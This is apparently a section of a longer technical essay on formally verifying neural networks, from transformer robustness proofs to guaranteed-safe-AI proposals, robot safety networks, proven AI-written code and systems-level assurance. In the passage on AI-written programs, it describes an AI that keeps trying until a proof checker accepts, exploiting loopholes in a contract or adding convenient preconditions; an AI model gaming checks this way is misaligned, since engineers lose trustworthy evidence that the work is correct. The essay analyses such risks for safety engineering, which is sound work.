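Language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding and then mix information between tokens in attention layers. Attention multiplies numbers that all depend on the input, which makes bounds looser. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x times x lies between 0 and 1, but interval analysis treats the two factors as unrelated and gives −1 to 1.

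The transformers in the 2026 verification competition are small. Ladner and colleagues describe two image classifiers, one with two layers and one with three, which their designers deliberately kept shallow and narrow. The classifiers label about 60% of test images correctly. The property to be verified is that the label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

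Another benchmark, for text, includes a network that has to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first converts the question into 30 numbers, which the network, with 128 hidden neurons, then classifies. For each question, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box that contains the numbers for all of them. A proof shows that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in that box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so the numbers for a new rewording may fall outside the box.

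Verification methods for transformers are improving. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, verified many robustness properties that earlier methods could not, and the advantage of their bounds over those of earlier methods was larger in deeper networks.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to certify that a complete GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token when every number in the embeddings shifts slightly. At the largest shift they tested, they succeeded for 40% of 50 samples.

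The certificate limits how sensitive the model is to small shifts, but it covers no text except the original. Shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% as large as the change from replacing one token with its nearest neighbour, so the region is too small to contain anything else a user could type. Running the model once already shows the next token for the original text.

The method replaces the layers with a linear approximation, estimates the error by sampling, and doubles the estimate for safety. Because it relies on sampling, it also isn't strictly a proof. Zhang and colleagues did derive a strict bound on the error, but on a small test network it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

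Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-2's first layer don't depend on the sampled estimate. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads (units that determine which tokens the network draws information from) as detectors of repeated words. Using 60 sentences with a repeated name, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that shifts of 0.0005 don't change which token gets the most attention. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other. Researchers can use such a proof to correct their explanation of the network, but it doesn't show that the network's answers are safe.

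Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used larger regions, built by replacing words in sentences with synonyms. They report that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they worked on one layer at a time. Their proofs concern the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret a language model. Each of these networks approximates a layer but has features with readable labels, such as "pathogen". A safety auditor who relies on the labels needs to know that the approximation is accurate.

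Ladner and Althoff proved that no number in the output of an imitation of an early GPT-2 layer differs from the original by more than 1. Rewording a sentence can change the original's numbers by about as much. Imitations of later layers were less accurate, and attacks confirmed that the errors were real, not just a result of loose bounds. Retraining one imitation reduced its proven error bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were then certain to stay in the top 20 under rewording.

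Proofs about individual layers can be joined into a proof about the whole model only if everything that leaves one layer lies inside the region verified for the next. For one layer of GPT-2, the verified region was still about five times too small. The property to be proved may also be false. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases, though some of those changes may be reasonable, since nobody has specified the right next token.

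Parameter count is only part of the difficulty, because the competition's largest image classifier has slightly more parameters than GPT-2. But the largest open-weight language models have around a trillion, some 8,000 times as many. Spreading the weights over several GPUs eases the memory limit but doesn't remove it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that once a verifier starts splitting cases, most of the memory goes to the slopes it adjusts for each neuron rather than the weights.

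### A small provable network behind a large one

Robot designers can leave the large model unverified and prove something about a smaller network that determines the robot's actions. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split a robot's controller this way in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*. A foundation model condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A safety network with two layers of 32 neurons receives this list together with readings from simple sensors, such as 11 laser distances, and outputs the action.

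Each safety property forbids certain actions for certain sensor readings, such as driving forward when an obstacle is close ahead. The proof must hold for every list of numbers the foundation model could send, so it applies even if the model misreads the image or reports an object that isn't there, regardless of how many parameters the model has.

In four simulated setups, the verifier certified between 79% and 99% of the safety network's possible inputs in at most 55 minutes. Outside the certified region, a conventional guard checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The robots broke no safety rules in the simulated tests with the guard, compared with violation rates of up to 2.7% without it. In one setup, the guard reduced the share of completed tasks from 80% to 68%.

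The certificate gives 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe, but a robot doesn't visit all parts of that region equally often. If it visits some states 20 times as often as an even spread would imply, the paper's formula allows unsafe actions in about 8% of steps in the indoor navigation task. A physical robot completed 18 runs with the guard and had no collisions, but it collided in five of 18 runs without the guard. By the formula for failure-free tests, the 18 guarded runs support only the claim that the collision rate with the guard is below about 15%.

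Corsi and colleagues also exclude hazards that the simple sensors can't measure. Their example is a glass too near the edge of a table. The foundation model might detect that danger, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees for much more ambitious tasks. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of an action, a formal safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI's output or plan against the other two. The UK research funding agency ARIA has a related programme called Safeguarded AI.

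The vancomycin example shows the idea on a small scale. The world model is the formula for how a dose raises the concentration in the blood, the specification is the safe limit, and the verifier checks that the concentration stays below it. If the verifier checks each proposed dose, a model of any size can make the proposal, which is the main attraction because verifiers can't handle the largest networks. A world model also lets the verifier check a long plan before anyone carries it out, while a simple guard may react only when danger is close.

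A proof, however, covers only the world model. In the earlier example, the verifier would approve 400 mg because the model assumes that each 100 mg adds at most 1.5 mg per litre. If each 100 mg actually adds 3 mg per litre in this patient, the concentration rises from 14 to 26, exceeding the limit of 20 and endangering the patient even though the proof contains no mistake.

Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to make exact predictions. If it allows for any increase up to 3, the verifier approves at most 200 mg and the patient is safe. This works when somebody knows the range. But suppose an AI proposes a new economic policy or releases a modified organism. A range that covered everything people or ecosystems might do would include disasters for almost any plan, so the verifier would reject nearly all of them. A narrower range would let some plans through, but nobody could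 be sure it included what would actually happen.

Another reply is to compare the world model's predictions with reality and stop when they disagree. A doctor can measure the drug's concentration after each dose and change the treatment. Monitoring helps less when the harm is irreversible or appears years later.

The specification is just as hard to get right. The limit on vancomycin also allows a plan that gives almost no drug. "Do no harm" would rule that plan out, but it isn't a formula. AI could help write specifications and world models, as it now writes proofs. People would still have to judge whether the specifications and models are right, and a more detailed world model takes longer to review.

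Bloomfield and Rushby consider the proposal an exception among safety plans for advanced AI, most of which rely on weak tests and adjustments to the model itself. But they find only three of their eight steps in it: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the result. They concede that the others may be implicit, but object because hazard analysis, checking the requirements and the safety case are the hardest steps and the most likely to go wrong. The accident record in aviation supports them, since most errors that reach service come from requirements.

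The dosing network and the robots show that the approach can work when a few measurements describe the hazard, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone can build an adequate world model of a society.

### Proving what the AI produces

A more modest plan is to have the AI write software and prove that the software is correct. Claude's work on 123 open-source libraries showed that this can be done on a large scale for one limited kind of property. For the furnace trip, an engineer would write the contract and give it to a language model, which would return a program and a proof. If the model put the reset line in the wrong place, the proof would fail.

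Nobody has to trust the language model for the properties proved, because a correct proof checker would catch its errors. The model also isn't needed while the furnace runs. By contrast, a model that chooses actions while the system is running needs a check on every action.

The contract needs more care when an AI writes the program than when a human does. The first version of the furnace contract allowed the program to clear the latch in its last line. A programmer who understands furnaces would be unlikely to do that, but an AI that keeps trying until the checker accepts its work might, because it only has to satisfy the contract. The AI could also make a proof easier by adding a precondition, such as "nobody presses reset during a demand". The engineers therefore have to finalize the contract before the AI starts and prevent the AI from changing it.

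If the same AI writes both the contract and the program, one misunderstanding can affect both, and the proof will succeed despite it. AI can help look for gaps in a contract, but somebody who understands the hazard should decide what the contract requires. Somebody also has to look for code that no requirement explains, which becomes a large job when an AI can write thousands of lines in an hour.

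Many applications need a language model while they run, but engineers can still prove properties of the ordinary code around it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) explicitly separates the model, which remains unverified, from structured computations that Lean can check. Of the 46 formal statements Koomullil audited, 17 need no axioms. The rest rely on Lean's standard axioms and on declared assumptions, including some about the answers a model or a person gives.

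Suppose an AI assistant proposes bank payments. Proven code can ensure that payments never exceed £500 a day or go to an account the customer hasn't approved, but not that the customer wanted a particular payment. The same is true of anything an AI produces. Software can check a program or a timetable against exact rules, but it can't determine whether medical advice is suitable or a news summary is fair.

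### Assuring a system or a model

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers should assure "safe use of AI" and stop trying to produce "safe AI". A hazard exists only in an environment, so nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing what it will do and where. A model that gets one drug dose in a thousand wrong may be acceptable if a pharmacist checks every dose, but not if it controls a pump.

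The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a function in a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI regulators to concentrate likewise on the deployed system, and to require outside monitoring, diverse components and a safe response to failure. They expect many errors to remain in a language model after extra training, because it has huge numbers of defects that are each very rare.

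AI companies and governments nevertheless assess models before their uses are known. They often test for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a model can do harm through its capabilities even when it works correctly. When a malicious user chooses the purpose, no responsible developer will have written a safety case for it. If the model's weights are public, users can also remove any guard the developer put around it. An assessment before release may then be the last chance to prevent the harm, so the argument for assuring systems doesn't make model assessments unnecessary.

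In their October 2025 paper, the two authors also call the threat from superintelligent AI remote, because they consider current technology a long way from real intelligence. A year later, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found the algorithms that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the result whose consequences Brunner and colleagues worked out. Their estimate of the threat is therefore a poor reason to give dangerous abilities less attention.

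Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism of how assessors choose risks is stronger. In their 2024 paper, they note that safety commitments concentrate on catastrophes without explaining how these were selected, while small harms can become intolerable on a large scale. If a model gives a billion answers a day and one in a million causes harm, a thousand cause harm every day. They propose choosing representative applications and taking each through all eight steps. Nuclear engineers similarly design for the largest credible earthquake or flood, although Bloomfield and Rushby admit that a list of such cases may be hard to complete for AI.

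An assessment of a model can also supply evidence for later safety cases. Aircraft makers can fit a certified engine because the engine's maker has stated its operating limits. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be a set of narrow, measured claims, such as how often the model misreads a dose in a typed English prescription. A hospital whose prescriptions resemble those in the test could use that figure in its own safety case, but it could not use a general statement that the model is safe.
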